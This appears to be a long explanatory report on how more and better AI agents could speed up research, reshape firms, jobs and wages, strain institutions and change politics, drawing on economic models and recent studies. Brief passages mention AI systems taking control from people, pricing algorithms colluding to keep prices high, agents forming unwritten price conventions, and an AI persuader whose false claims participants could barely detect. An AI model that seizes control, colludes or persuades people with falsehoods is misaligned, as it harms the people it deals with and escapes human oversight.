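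Finally, Thorstad argues that large increases in computing power have brought only modest increases in ability. His examples include chess programs, whose ratings rose only linearly as programmers gave them exponentially more compute. Ord, though not responding to Thorstad, points out that chess ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so the same progress is exponential when measured by a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent. This weakens the chess example, but Thorstad also cites weather forecasting and the prediction of oil reserves, where better results have required similarly large increases in compute.

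The philosopher David Chalmers argued that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, who invented a computer when an average person would have invented nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the beginning of the field, when easy discoveries remained. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. A more intelligent agent could therefore be no better at AI research.

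Thorstad concedes that AI may advance somewhat beyond its current level despite diminishing returns. His argument is strongest against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude. It gives much less reason to doubt a few years of faster research, which could still affect the economy substantially.

### What AI companies measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to its own AI systems, but that AI can't yet design and build its successor without people.

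Favaro and Wright (2026) of Anthropic tried to measure automation in more detail. They divided the company's work on its models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic published only the totals, so he couldn't use the catalogue in his estimate of capability.

Outsiders also can't check which tasks Anthropic counted or how generous its ratings were. An AI company has reasons to make its products look capable and may also have reasons to make its progress look safe.

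Even an accurate share wouldn't show how much faster research had become. If AI could do a quarter of research tasks instantly and all the human researchers moved to the remaining tasks, research output could rise at most about 2.1-fold under Tadepalli's formula, even with unlimited agents. With the lower elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, the limit would be about 1.5-fold.

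AI companies report different statistics on how much AI speeds up their research, which makes comparison hard. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI. The economists found no data on what companies spend running AI for research. Without that data, outsiders can't tell how much of any speed-up comes from running more agents and how much from running better ones.

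## How would more agents or better agents change firms, jobs and wages?

A company that can run more agents, or better ones, also has to decide how to organise them. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why one giant firm doesn't employ everyone. Part of the answer is that large organisations are hard to run. People can keep track of only so many colleagues, details get lost each time work changes hands, and employees have their own aims.

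In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) ask what happens to this limit when some workers are AI. Their model rests on two differences between AI and people. First, a company can copy an AI programmer for the cost of the computing power, while the number of good human programmers is fixed, at least for a while. Second, AI agents may not share human limits on coordination, because copies of one model can hand over everything they are working on and pursue the same goal.

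### Competence and coordination

In the model, competence is how much a firm of a given size produces per worker, and coordination is how output per worker changes as the firm grows. The main example uses this formula:

output per worker = competence × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

m is the number of workers, counting both people and AI copies, and c is their average coordination. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work. It rises quickly in small firms, then levels off, and never multiplies output by more than about 5.8. The last term accounts for the output lost to coordinating. Each time a large firm doubles in size, output per worker falls by about 16% if c is 0.75 and by about 3% if c is 0.95.

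Output per worker therefore peaks at a certain size:

best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − c) − 1

| Average coordination | Best size of the firm |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.78 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

This second formula doesn't include competence, so a company that doubles its agents' competence gets twice as much from each of them, but its best size stays the same. Better coordination raises the best size, and when coordination is 1 or higher, a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one.

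### Why a mixed team can beat a better AI

The example has fourteen human workers. Six are coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing. Six are writers, with the reverse scores. Two are coordinators, who score 1 at both but have a coordination of 0.97, compared with 0.75 for everyone else. A firm needs both coding and writing, so its competence is

2 ÷ (1/average coding score + 1/average writing score)

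A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8 because their weak writing limits the benefit of their strong coding. In a firm with equal numbers of coders and writers, average coding and writing skill are both 5, and the firm's competence is also 5. Pay in this table is given as a multiple of the cost of running one AI copy, although no AI is available yet.

| Workers | Best arrangement | Output per worker | Pay |
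|---|---|---|---|
| 6 coders | one firm of six | 5.0 | 1.49 |
| 6 coders, 6 writers | two mixed firms of six | 13.8 | 4.13 |
| The same, plus 2 coordinators | two mixed firms of seven | 13.0 | specialists 4.15, coordinators 2.41 |

The coders' pay nearly triples when the writers arrive, although the coders' skills haven't changed. The coordinators score lowest on any individual test and would earn 0.70 working alone. In a firm, they earn more than three times that because they raise everyone's output.

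Suppose a company can run an AI that scores 4 at both coding and writing. Its competence is 4, more than twice that of any of the fourteen people. But a firm of its copies also has a competence of 4, because identical copies can't make up for one another's weaknesses. If the AI's coordination is 0.80, a firm of the best size produces about 12.2 per copy, less than the 13.8 per worker that the coders and writers produce together. Imas and colleagues call the coders and writers' advantage "mosaic intelligence".

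The example may understate the mixed team's advantage over the AI. The formula counts each worker's two scores equally towards the firm's averages, as if coders spent half their time writing, which they do badly. If coders only coded and writers only wrote, the mixed team's competence would be 2.25 times the AI's, instead of 1.25 times.

However, the model allows only one type of AI. If a company combined an AI that is good at coding with another that is good at writing, people would lose much of this advantage. Copies of several different AIs might be able to replace a varied team, even though copies of a single AI can't.

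### Four kinds of AI

Imas and colleagues add four versions of AI to the economy of fourteen people. The first roughly matches the average person working alone. The other three have superhuman task skills, coordination above 1, or both. Firms can sell in a very large market or in a small one where demand runs out at 200 units. Anyone who would earn less than 0.25 prefers not to work.

| | No AI | Average human level | Superhuman skill | Coordination above 1 | Both |
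|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI task skill | – | 1.69 | 12 | 1.69 | 12 |
| AI coordination | – | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.60 | 1.05 |
| Best size of an AI-only firm | – | 7 | 7 | no limit | no limit |
| Specialist's pay | 4.15 | 2.90 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Coordinator's pay | 2.41 | 1.30 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Specialists with jobs | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Coordinators with jobs | 2 | 2 | 2 | about 1 | 0 |

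Nobody loses a job to AI at the average human level, but specialists' pay falls by 30%. They produce as much as before, but the price of their product falls by a third in the large market because firms can add AI copies until the price just covers the cost of running them. A specialist's pay then buys slightly more of this product than before, but less of everything else.

Superhuman skill lowers the price by more than 90%, but AI-only firms still work best with about seven copies. Coordinators now earn more than specialists, because a company with highly skilled agents gains little from another coder, while someone who helps those agents work together raises the output of all of them.

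With a coordination above 1, the large market ends up with one giant AI firm, even if its agents are only as skilled as an average person. A large number of ordinary agents changes the economy most in this case. The specialists keep their jobs in the small market, which can't absorb a giant firm's output. The coordinators do worse because AI now does the work that made them valuable.

When AI is superhuman in both respects, all twelve specialists still work and supply most of the small market. They can compete because they will work for about a quarter of what an AI copy costs. This result applies to AI that has only just passed the threshold, and Imas and colleagues don't model further improvement.

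Whether people keep their jobs also depends on the lowest wage they will accept. If they refuse to work for less than the cost of one copy of the AI, all twelve specialists can lose their jobs to AI with a skill of 4 and a coordination of 0.85, which is far from superhuman.

### Gradual and sudden job loss

How quickly people lose work depends on whether they work alongside AI or in firms that compete with it. Imas and colleagues illustrate this with two examples in which nobody will work for less than an AI copy costs.

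In the first case, specialists and AI copies work together in one firm. The AI's coordination stays at 0.96 while its task skill rises from 3 to 3.4. Each specialist improves the firm's average skill but worsens its average coordination, and the improvement in skill shrinks as the AI gets more skilled. The firm employs 4.58 specialists when the AI's skill is 3 (the model allows fractions of people), 2.39 when it is 3.15, and none when it reaches about 3.3. Even this gradual decline begins only after AI has driven firms staffed entirely by people out of the small market.

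In the second example, the AI's skill stays at 4 while its coordination rises from 0.80. At first, all twelve specialists have jobs. As coordination approaches 0.85, they are working in human-only firms that compete with AI-only ones. Near 0.852, the AI-only firms become cheaper, and all twelve lose their jobs at once. Employment doesn't drop before then, but pay falls from 1.14 to 1, which gives some warning.

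Cheaper computing could have the same effect as better coordination, because an employer that can afford enough copies of an existing agent doesn't need a better one to replace people. With the AI's coordination still at 0.80, the formulas imply that a fall of about 12% in the cost of running a copy would also put all twelve out of work.

The jump is this large partly because the example is simple. All twelve specialists are equally productive in a balanced team and will accept the same minimum pay, so they reach the limit together. Real firms have different costs, customers and contracts, so they would fail at different times. A sudden loss for one type of firm, such as small translation agencies, could look gradual in national employment figures.

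The same economy can also go through both patterns. In the model, better AI coordination can turn an industry of mixed firms into one where people and AI work separately. If that happened, several years of slow job losses would be a poor guide to what comes next.

### What a person is worth beside AI

A firm that uses both people and AI will pay a person up to the cost of the AI copies that person replaces. Someone with exactly the AI's abilities is therefore worth the cost of one copy, but someone who is worse at every task can be worth more if they coordinate better.

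Imas and colleagues give a formula for what the first person would add to an AI-only firm, as a share of the cost of one copy:

value = best relative skill + (person's coordination − AI's coordination) × ln(1 + firm size)

Suppose a person does every task half as well as the AI but has a coordination of 0.95. In the paper's example, the gain from dividing up work is smaller than before, so AI-only firms have 1.5 copies when the AI's coordination is 0.80 and 4 copies when it is 0.90.

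| AI's coordination | Value of half the skill | Value of better coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.58 |

If people accept 0.60 or more, firms hire them in the first case but not in the second. The AI is equally skilled at individual tasks in both cases, so testing it on those tasks would not reveal the change.

A person's pay can also rise before it falls. In one of the paper's simulations, AI improves in both skill and coordination, and firms grow. Coordination matters more in a larger firm, so human coordinators earn more at first, but their pay falls as AI catches up. If firms had kept the same size and staff, their pay would have fallen from the start. A rise in managers' pay after a company adopts AI is therefore weak evidence that their jobs are safe.

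### How much weight the model can bear

Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, stress repeatedly that these scenarios are not forecasts, and they admit that the formula in the example is somewhat "ad hoc". The human coordination scores of 0.75 and 0.97 and the figure of 1.75 are invented, so the model can show how a change in AI could affect firms, but not when or by how much.

Several of its assumptions favour giant firms. It assumes that companies can rent any number of AI copies at the same price, while actual buyers of chips, memory and electricity face shortages. It also represents coordination with one fixed number, whatever the size of the group. Real agents might gain from each new member up to a hundred and then begin to interfere with one another. Such agents would seem to have crossed the threshold in a small experiment, but they would never produce a giant firm.

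The giant firm also emerges fully only in an extremely large market. Just above the threshold, size gives a modest advantage. By the model's formula for very large firms, a firm ten times as large as its competitor has unit costs about 10% lower at a coordination of 1.05 and 58% lower at 1.6. A 10% advantage might not be enough to overcome a competitor's better product or a regulator's objections. Imas and colleagues expect regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to prevent a single firm from taking over.

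Other assumptions leave out ways people could benefit. The model has no new products or occupations, and nobody retrains. It compares economies with different kinds of AI but doesn't describe the years in between, when someone who loses one job might find another.

The central question is whether AI escapes human limits on coordination. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, predicts that AI firms will have populations orders of magnitude larger than those of today's biggest companies, because millions of copies could share everything they learn without loss. But copying a model does not let one agent take in what a million others have written. *Multi agent AI systems are organizations*, a summary from the business school INSEAD, describes research in which the failures from 1,642 runs of agent groups fit almost perfectly into the problems that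 every organisation has to solve. If so, copying removes some causes of poor coordination, such as conflicting career ambitions, but agents must still divide up work and fit the pieces together.

### What would show that AI had crossed the threshold

The most direct test of coordination is to double the number of identical agents, keep the compute per agent fixed, and measure how much output grows. If output more than doubles with each doubling of agents, coordination is above 1. Estimates by Toby Ord that Imas and colleagues cite put today's systems between 0.48 and 0.68. At those values, doubling the number of agents multiplies output by only 1.4 to 1.6, which fits the diminishing gains in the experiments with up to 1,024 agents.

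The test is difficult because it needs a good measure of output. The value of finished work would be a better measure than the share of software tests passed. Imas and colleagues also note that Ord's figures leave out the value of finishing sooner, which is a major reason to use many agents.

Near the threshold, a small improvement could have a large effect. In the example, raising coordination from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the best firm size from 34 to 174, but tests of single agents would not detect the improvement. Far from the threshold, large gains in skill can leave firms about the same size.

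Company data could provide a second sign. Startups built around AI employ about 25% fewer people than comparable ones, according to research that Imas and colleagues cite. This fits their expectation that firms will at first get smaller, as each manager does more with the help of agents. But a startup with 15 employees and 2,000 agents is small only in its number of employees, so they recommend counting agents too. They also recommend comparing what firms spend on staff and on AI, and tracking the share of each market that AI-only firms supply.

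Once AI has crossed the threshold, the number of agents in a giant firm could fall again, because better coordination lets fewer agents produce the same output and customers will buy only so much. A falling number of agents could therefore mean that AI has become more capable.

### Agents that make markets cheaper to use

Coase also argued that firms exist because using markets is costly. A company has to find suppliers, compare prices, negotiate contracts and check the work. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents could make all of this much cheaper. An agent can ask a thousand suppliers for quotes, negotiate with many at once and keep going for months, because the only expense of running it is computing power.

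Suppose a publisher's own staff can translate a book for 100. An outside firm charges 80, but finding the firm, agreeing terms and checking the result costs another 30. The publisher uses its own staff because 100 is less than 110. If agents cut the 30 to 10, the outside translation costs 90 in total, and the publisher closes its translation department. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to change what companies make and what they buy, but they don't predict that firms will shrink.

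Agents can also make firms cheaper to manage, which has the opposite effect. If managing the translators accounted for 25 of the publisher's original cost of 100, and agents cut that to 5, the work would cost 80 in-house and the department would stay open. Whether firms grow or shrink depends on which falls more, the cost of managing work in-house or the cost of buying it from outside. In a co-written chapter, Hitzig (2025) gives a reason to expect larger firms. AI can write down knowledge that used to exist only in the heads of local staff, and it can process far more information than a manager can, so central control becomes more efficient.

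Search by AI agents also has limits that adding more agents can't remove. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" look for matches on people's behalf. Each clone can search an unlimited population, but it represents its owner with small errors. When enough different qualities matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates in person. Similarly, if a company's hiring agents represent its needs slightly wrongly, it may hire better through two good interviews than through a million agent searches.

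When everyone has an agent, easier searching can also make good matches harder to find. In an example from Shahidi and colleagues, each job applicant's agent sends a thousand tailored letters, so employers have to sort through far more of them and may find it harder to pick the right person.

Trust is another obstacle to replacing firms with markets. An owner can create or delete an agent at any time, so the agent may have no reputation to protect. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) therefore assumes that agents can't rely on each other's promises unless something makes them binding, and develops contracts for that purpose. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that someone must also be able to defend the result. A hospital could buy a diagnosis from an outside agent for almost nothing, but it would still need to know who is responsible if the diagnosis is wrong.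 Firms may keep work in-house when mistakes would be serious, even if buying it would be cheaper.

### Who earns the gains from cheap copying

A surgeon with a rare skill can charge a high price because patients have few alternatives. If a company can copy an AI with the same skill for the cost of compute, the skill is no longer scarce, and competition pushes its price down towards that cost. Specialists' pay falls for this reason in the example of fourteen workers, even when all of them keep their jobs.

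Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to have less power over prices than human agents. Estate agents and other human intermediaries often take a percentage of a sale, and the best of them are scarce. An AI agent doesn't need a reward, and its provider can supply as many copies as customers want. But if an agent negotiates better when it uses more compute, people with more at stake will pay for more compute. Both sides in a lawsuit could spend heavily on their agents, and much of the gain would go to whoever sells the compute.

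In Imas and colleagues' model, active firms only break even. Buyers gain from lower prices, and people with scarce skills may still earn a premium, but nobody profits from owning the AI. These results assume that competing firms can all rent the same AI at cost. In practice, only a company that has an AI can copy it cheaply, and the AI's owner can forbid everyone else to copy it.

Prices and earnings could differ greatly depending on whether companies compete or one company alone owns the AI. If the AI has superhuman skill, competition lowers the price in the large market from 0.30 to about 0.028. On the same demand curve, a company that alone owned the AI would make the most profit by charging about 0.16, nearly six times its cost. Buyers would still pay less than before, and balanced teams of people selling at the owner's price could earn about 2.2 per worker, compared with 0.39 under competition.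 But much of the gain from the AI would go to its owner.

Having several owners might not prevent this. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and evidence that this has happened at German petrol stations. Shahidi and colleagues warn that a few companies control the compute, data and distribution needed for the best models. They suggest that regulators guarantee access to essential infrastructure and require different companies' agents to be compatible, so customers can switch.

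## How might social and political change speed up?

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a compressed century, in which all the discoveries made between 1925 and 2025 arrive in the decade after 1925. The first person walks on the Moon in mid-1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb explodes about 200 days later.

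MacAskill and Moorhouse expect change to speed up unevenly, because human thought, conversation and learning are hard to speed up, and many institutions keep fixed schedules. They compare this to a century in which technology advances at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If people sped up tenfold along with technology, history would instead follow the same course in less time.

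One example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which lasted 13 days. If events had moved ten times as fast, it would have lasted about 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

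The example fits even acceleration better than uneven acceleration. If people kept their old pace, two governments could still take 13 days to resolve a crisis, unless new weapons forced them to respond faster. But new kinds of weapons would appear ten times as often, so there could be more crises, and officials would have a tenth of the time to understand each weapon before the next one arrived.

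Fixed schedules have a similar effect. If technology advanced ten times as fast, a president elected for four years would govern through 40 years' worth of change at today's pace. In 2020, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because they must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note. At the faster pace, technology would advance as much in those 15 days as it now does in five months.

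They think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. This forecast depends on their projections of AI research effort and on experiments not slowing research too much.

### The challenges they expect

MacAskill and Moorhouse list "grand challenges" that such a decade would bring, many of which involve decisions that would be hard to reverse. They don't sort the challenges by whether they come from more agents or more capable ones, but their descriptions allow a rough division.

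| Challenge | What it would mostly require |
|---|---|
| Armies and bureaucracies that always obey one ruler | Many agents |
| Surveillance of a whole population | Many agents |
| Deciding whether AI systems should have votes or other rights | Many agents |
| New biological weapons | Superhuman research |
| Political strategy that no human team can match | Superhuman agents |
| Discoveries that overturn moral or political beliefs | Superhuman research |
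| AI systems taking control from people | Both |
| A race to claim resources in space | Both |

Dictators now depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. A dictator with enough obedient agents and robots could do without these people, even if each agent was no more capable than the person it replaced. The number of agents would also matter if each copy of an AI had a vote, because whichever AI copied itself fastest would gain the most power.

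These challenges are mostly conjecture. There is more evidence about two ways AI could change institutions and politics sooner, by overloading institutions and by persuading people.

### Institutions built for human volumes

Writing a research paper, a lawsuit or a letter to a regulator used to take hours or months, which limited how many people sent one. AI removes much of that effort, but somebody still has to read the result. Volunteers who maintain open-source software face the same problem when strangers send them code.

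Suppose an office can handle 100 applications a week and receives 95. If applications rise by 42%, about 135 arrive each week and the backlog grows by 35. After a year, 1,820 applications are waiting, and a new one takes about 18 weeks to reach the front of the queue. If the office had been receiving only 50 a week, the same rise would bring it to 71, and no backlog would form.

Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, found that the journal *Organization Science* received 42% more submissions in the 23 months from January 2024 than in the 23 months from January 2022. The earlier period includes the first year after ChatGPT's release, so the comparison may understate the increase. They used detection software to estimate how much of each abstract AI had written. The number of submissions with little or no AI writing fell, and those with more AI writing accounted for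 nearly all of the growth. The writing also became harder to read, and the editors rejected almost all of the papers that relied heavily on AI.

The software detects only AI-written text, so it can't show how many authors used AI to improve their analysis. But the journal's editors clearly have more to read, and most of the extra papers have not been worth publishing. More capable agents might write better papers, but the editors would have no more time to read them.

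*Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) describes how other journals have responded. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* introduced an annual quota per author in July 2026, after its submissions tripled in a year. *The Accounting Review* allows each author eight new papers in two years. *California Management Review* already had limits but found they weren't enough, so it began charging a fee in September 2026.

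A limit on how many papers each author can submit can work because AI agents increase the number of papers but not the number of people who can be listed as authors. It also makes authors choose their best work. At one machine learning conference, authors' rankings of their papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores.

Institutions can also use AI to keep up. The AAAI conference, a large meeting of AI researchers, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), the organisers tried AI-written reviews on real submissions alongside the usual process. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical study of peer review, warns that editors may find it harder to direct reviewers to the best papers, because the features they use for a first screening may now be a less reliable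 guide to quality.

### More lawsuits and more public comments

Americans can sue in federal court without a lawyer, but they have to write a legal complaint. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) studied about 2.8 million civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions. The share of plaintiffs who represented themselves rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 16.9% after it. The number of cases they filed rose from 4,152 to 6,423 a quarter, while the number brought by lawyers fell slightly.

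A second count, in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), covers cases in which at least one side had no lawyer. In 89 court districts, the share of such cases stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022. By 2025, there were 62% more of them than in 2019, and 3% fewer other cases. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, because the share had been stable for so many years.

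Neither count proves that AI caused the rise. In two large categories of cases, Cohen-Sasson found strong signs of AI writing in 13.9% of the complaints that people had drafted without a court form. If that share held for all self-represented plaintiffs, that would be about 900 cases a quarter, well short of the increase of nearly 2,300. But the method would miss people who asked AI for advice and then wrote the complaint themselves.

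The complaints with signs of AI writing cited more legal authorities, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. AI may have led people to file weaker cases, or it may have written worse complaints. Either way, easier drafting seems to have brought more people into court without helping them win.

Public consultations are vulnerable too, because officials may treat the number of comments as a measure of public opinion. In June 2025, Southern California's air quality board voted 7 to 5 to reject a plan to phase out gas appliances, after receiving more than 20,000 comments against it. The agency's spokesperson called that number unusually high, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*. A *Los Angeles Times* story, republished by Government Technology, traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform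 for political campaigns.

AI's contribution is less certain. Planning Magazine says only that an AI platform "may have helped generate" the emails. It is also hard to know whether the emails changed any votes. If they did, it took no exceptional ability, since each email only had to look like a letter from a resident.

AI could help agencies deal with floods of comments. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes using it to group comments by issue and flag near-duplicates from a single source. Officials would then have to answer each argument, however many people had sent it. But this approach would discard information that a board may legitimately want, such as how many residents object. To count residents reliably, the agency would have to verify who they are.

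### Persuasion by more capable systems

Two changed votes would have reversed the air quality board's decision. An adviser persuasive enough to change them could have had as much effect as the 20,000 emails. Nobody has tested how well AI persuades members of a board like this, but there is now good evidence on how well it persuades ordinary people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The researchers measured the effect against a control group that had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

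| Persuaders | Effect on ratings, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI beat the debaters, who included four world champions, even though they had several advantages. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before the second experiment, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Out of 318 estimates for individual human persuaders, none was reliably better than the AI's average.

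The AI's messages averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also reduced the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

The AI was therefore superhuman at the task, but apparently because it could write more, not because it argued better line by line. A team of five or six debaters might write as many words in each 95 seconds, though they could not answer instantly. Nobody has tested such a team, so it is unclear whether more people could have matched the AI.

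Some of the claims were false, and participants could barely tell. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. If readers can't filter out false claims, accuracy depends on the companies that build these systems and the people who use them.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with the control group, canvassers who had raised money professionally increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

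These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on a new donation. Participants were also paid to take part, and they talked to strangers. A friend or a trusted doctor might be more persuasive than the debaters were.

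A campaign that wanted a lasting change in public opinion would probably have to repeat the conversations, so the number of agents would matter again. The canvassers had typically each held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. If each conversation took 14 minutes, 10,000 agents could hold that many in a quarter of an hour, but only if 10,000 people agreed to talk at once.

The companies that build the best systems could also gain power without running a campaign. If both sides of a contest use the same AI, the company that built it could favor one side by deciding which positions the AI will argue for. However, cheap access could let a small charity argue as well as a rich opponent.

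### Conventions among agents

Agents that deal mostly with one another may also develop rules that nobody wrote. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025) with groups of 24 to 200 agents. They repeatedly paired agents at random and asked each to pick a name from a list. Both agents earned points if they picked the same name and lost points if they didn't. Each agent was shown only its own recent rounds and wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

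The groups still settled on one name. Some names became the convention more often than others, even when agents tested alone showed no preference between them, so a company could not predict a group's choice by testing one agent. A large enough minority that always used a different name could also switch the whole group to that name.

Choosing a name, as the agents did in the experiment, is harmless, but agents might settle on conventions about prices, or about which customers to serve first, in the same way. They could do this much faster than people, because thousands of agents can deal with each other in minutes. The experiment did not show that this would happen in markets, so it is a conjecture. The naming conventions required many interacting agents, but not superhuman ones.

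### The view that intelligence is social

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of living and working together, and they reject the idea that the next one will be a single superior mind. Language let people build on what others had learned, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate work over longer periods than any member could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand how they affected the economy, but the system he worked in could manage that economy.

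They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents. They argue that even a single model reasons better when it debates with itself. In research by some of the same authors, models rewarded only for correct answers began to question and correct themselves as if several people were talking. Strengthening this behaviour improved the models' accuracy.

If Evans and colleagues are right, society should put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. A court works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a jury do, whoever fills those roles. Evans and colleagues suggest giving agents similar roles and having some of them check others. For example, a labour department's AI could examine a company's hiring system for discrimination.

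The historical evidence for this argument also fits another explanation. Among primates, species that live in larger groups tend to have larger brains, so group size and individual ability rose together. Chimpanzees would not have invented writing, however many there were, because they lacked the ability to learn language. Numbers may matter very little until individuals pass a threshold of ability like this one, and then matter enormously.

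The evidence from inside models is also ambiguous, because it suggests that different viewpoints improve reasoning, but all of those viewpoints came from one model. A company might therefore get the same benefit from a better model as from a larger group. The argument for larger groups is stronger in politics than in mathematics, because a society needs good decisions that its members also accept.

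### Why politics could stay slow

Political change often happens only after people leave their positions, and terms of office and the careers of company heads last for years. New treaties and institutions can also take years to negotiate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that even superintelligence would make these negotiations much faster.

Opinions also change as one generation replaces another. If people live for about 60 years after they reach voting age, roughly a sixth of the electorate changes in a decade. Over an ordinary century, several generations of voters respond to new technology. If a century of technological change happened in one decade, most voters would be the same people throughout, so opinions would have to shift mainly through people changing their minds.

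People may also become harder to convince. If AI can argue well for any position, people have good reason to trust good arguments less. That would protect voters against manipulation, but it would also make them slower to accept surprising truths.

AI could also speed up deliberation. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it could check claims, forecast the effects of policies and help rivals reach agreements. An AI negotiator could examine both sides' secrets, propose a deal and then delete everything else. There is some evidence that AI can correct false beliefs. In one experiment they cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted for a couple of months. But people could use the same skill to spread conspiracy theories.

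The time AI would save depends on which part of a decision is slow. Suppose a new safety rule takes two years, with twelve months for officials to study the evidence and write drafts, three for public comment and nine for politicians to reach a compromise. If AI agents did the studying and drafting in a day, the rule would still take a year. If technology were advancing at ten times today's pace, the rule would be as out of date when it took effect as a rule drafted ten years ago would be now.

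Better advice could shorten the bargaining too, but only if politicians used it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that purchasing rules and privacy concerns may keep advanced AI out of government offices, and that officials often choose advisers for their loyalty.

Some agreements also have to be made early. Two countries racing to build superintelligence might both prefer a guaranteed fifth of the resulting power and resources to a one-in-five chance of getting everything. While neither knew who would win, they could agree to share. Once one had won, it would have little reason to sign, however good the AI negotiators were.

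## How much has AI changed output and work so far?

Most of the changes described so far are still predictions. Software is the main exception, because programmers began using AI earlier than most other workers and keep detailed records of what they produce. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code. They estimated that AI was writing 29% of US functions in Python, a widely used programming language. It is less clear how much AI-written code reaches customers or adds to company earnings and national output.

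### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. The company would measure productivity by counting pull requests, sets of code changes that developers submit for review before adding them to a program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

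By the end of that period, active developers were submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. To separate AI's effect from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how output changed among developers whose AI use stayed the same. By their preferred estimate, AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more. The size of the effect is uncertain. Estimates of the average increase over all the months after adoption range from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method.

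The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They also worked only about one more day a month. But AI often writes longer code than people do, so the extra lines don't necessarily mean the work was more valuable. The gain was concentrated in newer code. In projects started before 2022, it was about 12% and could have been due to chance.

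Spending on AI rose faster than output, and human review did not keep up. The company's monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. Total pull requests more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later, and the number without human review rose from about 11 to 99.

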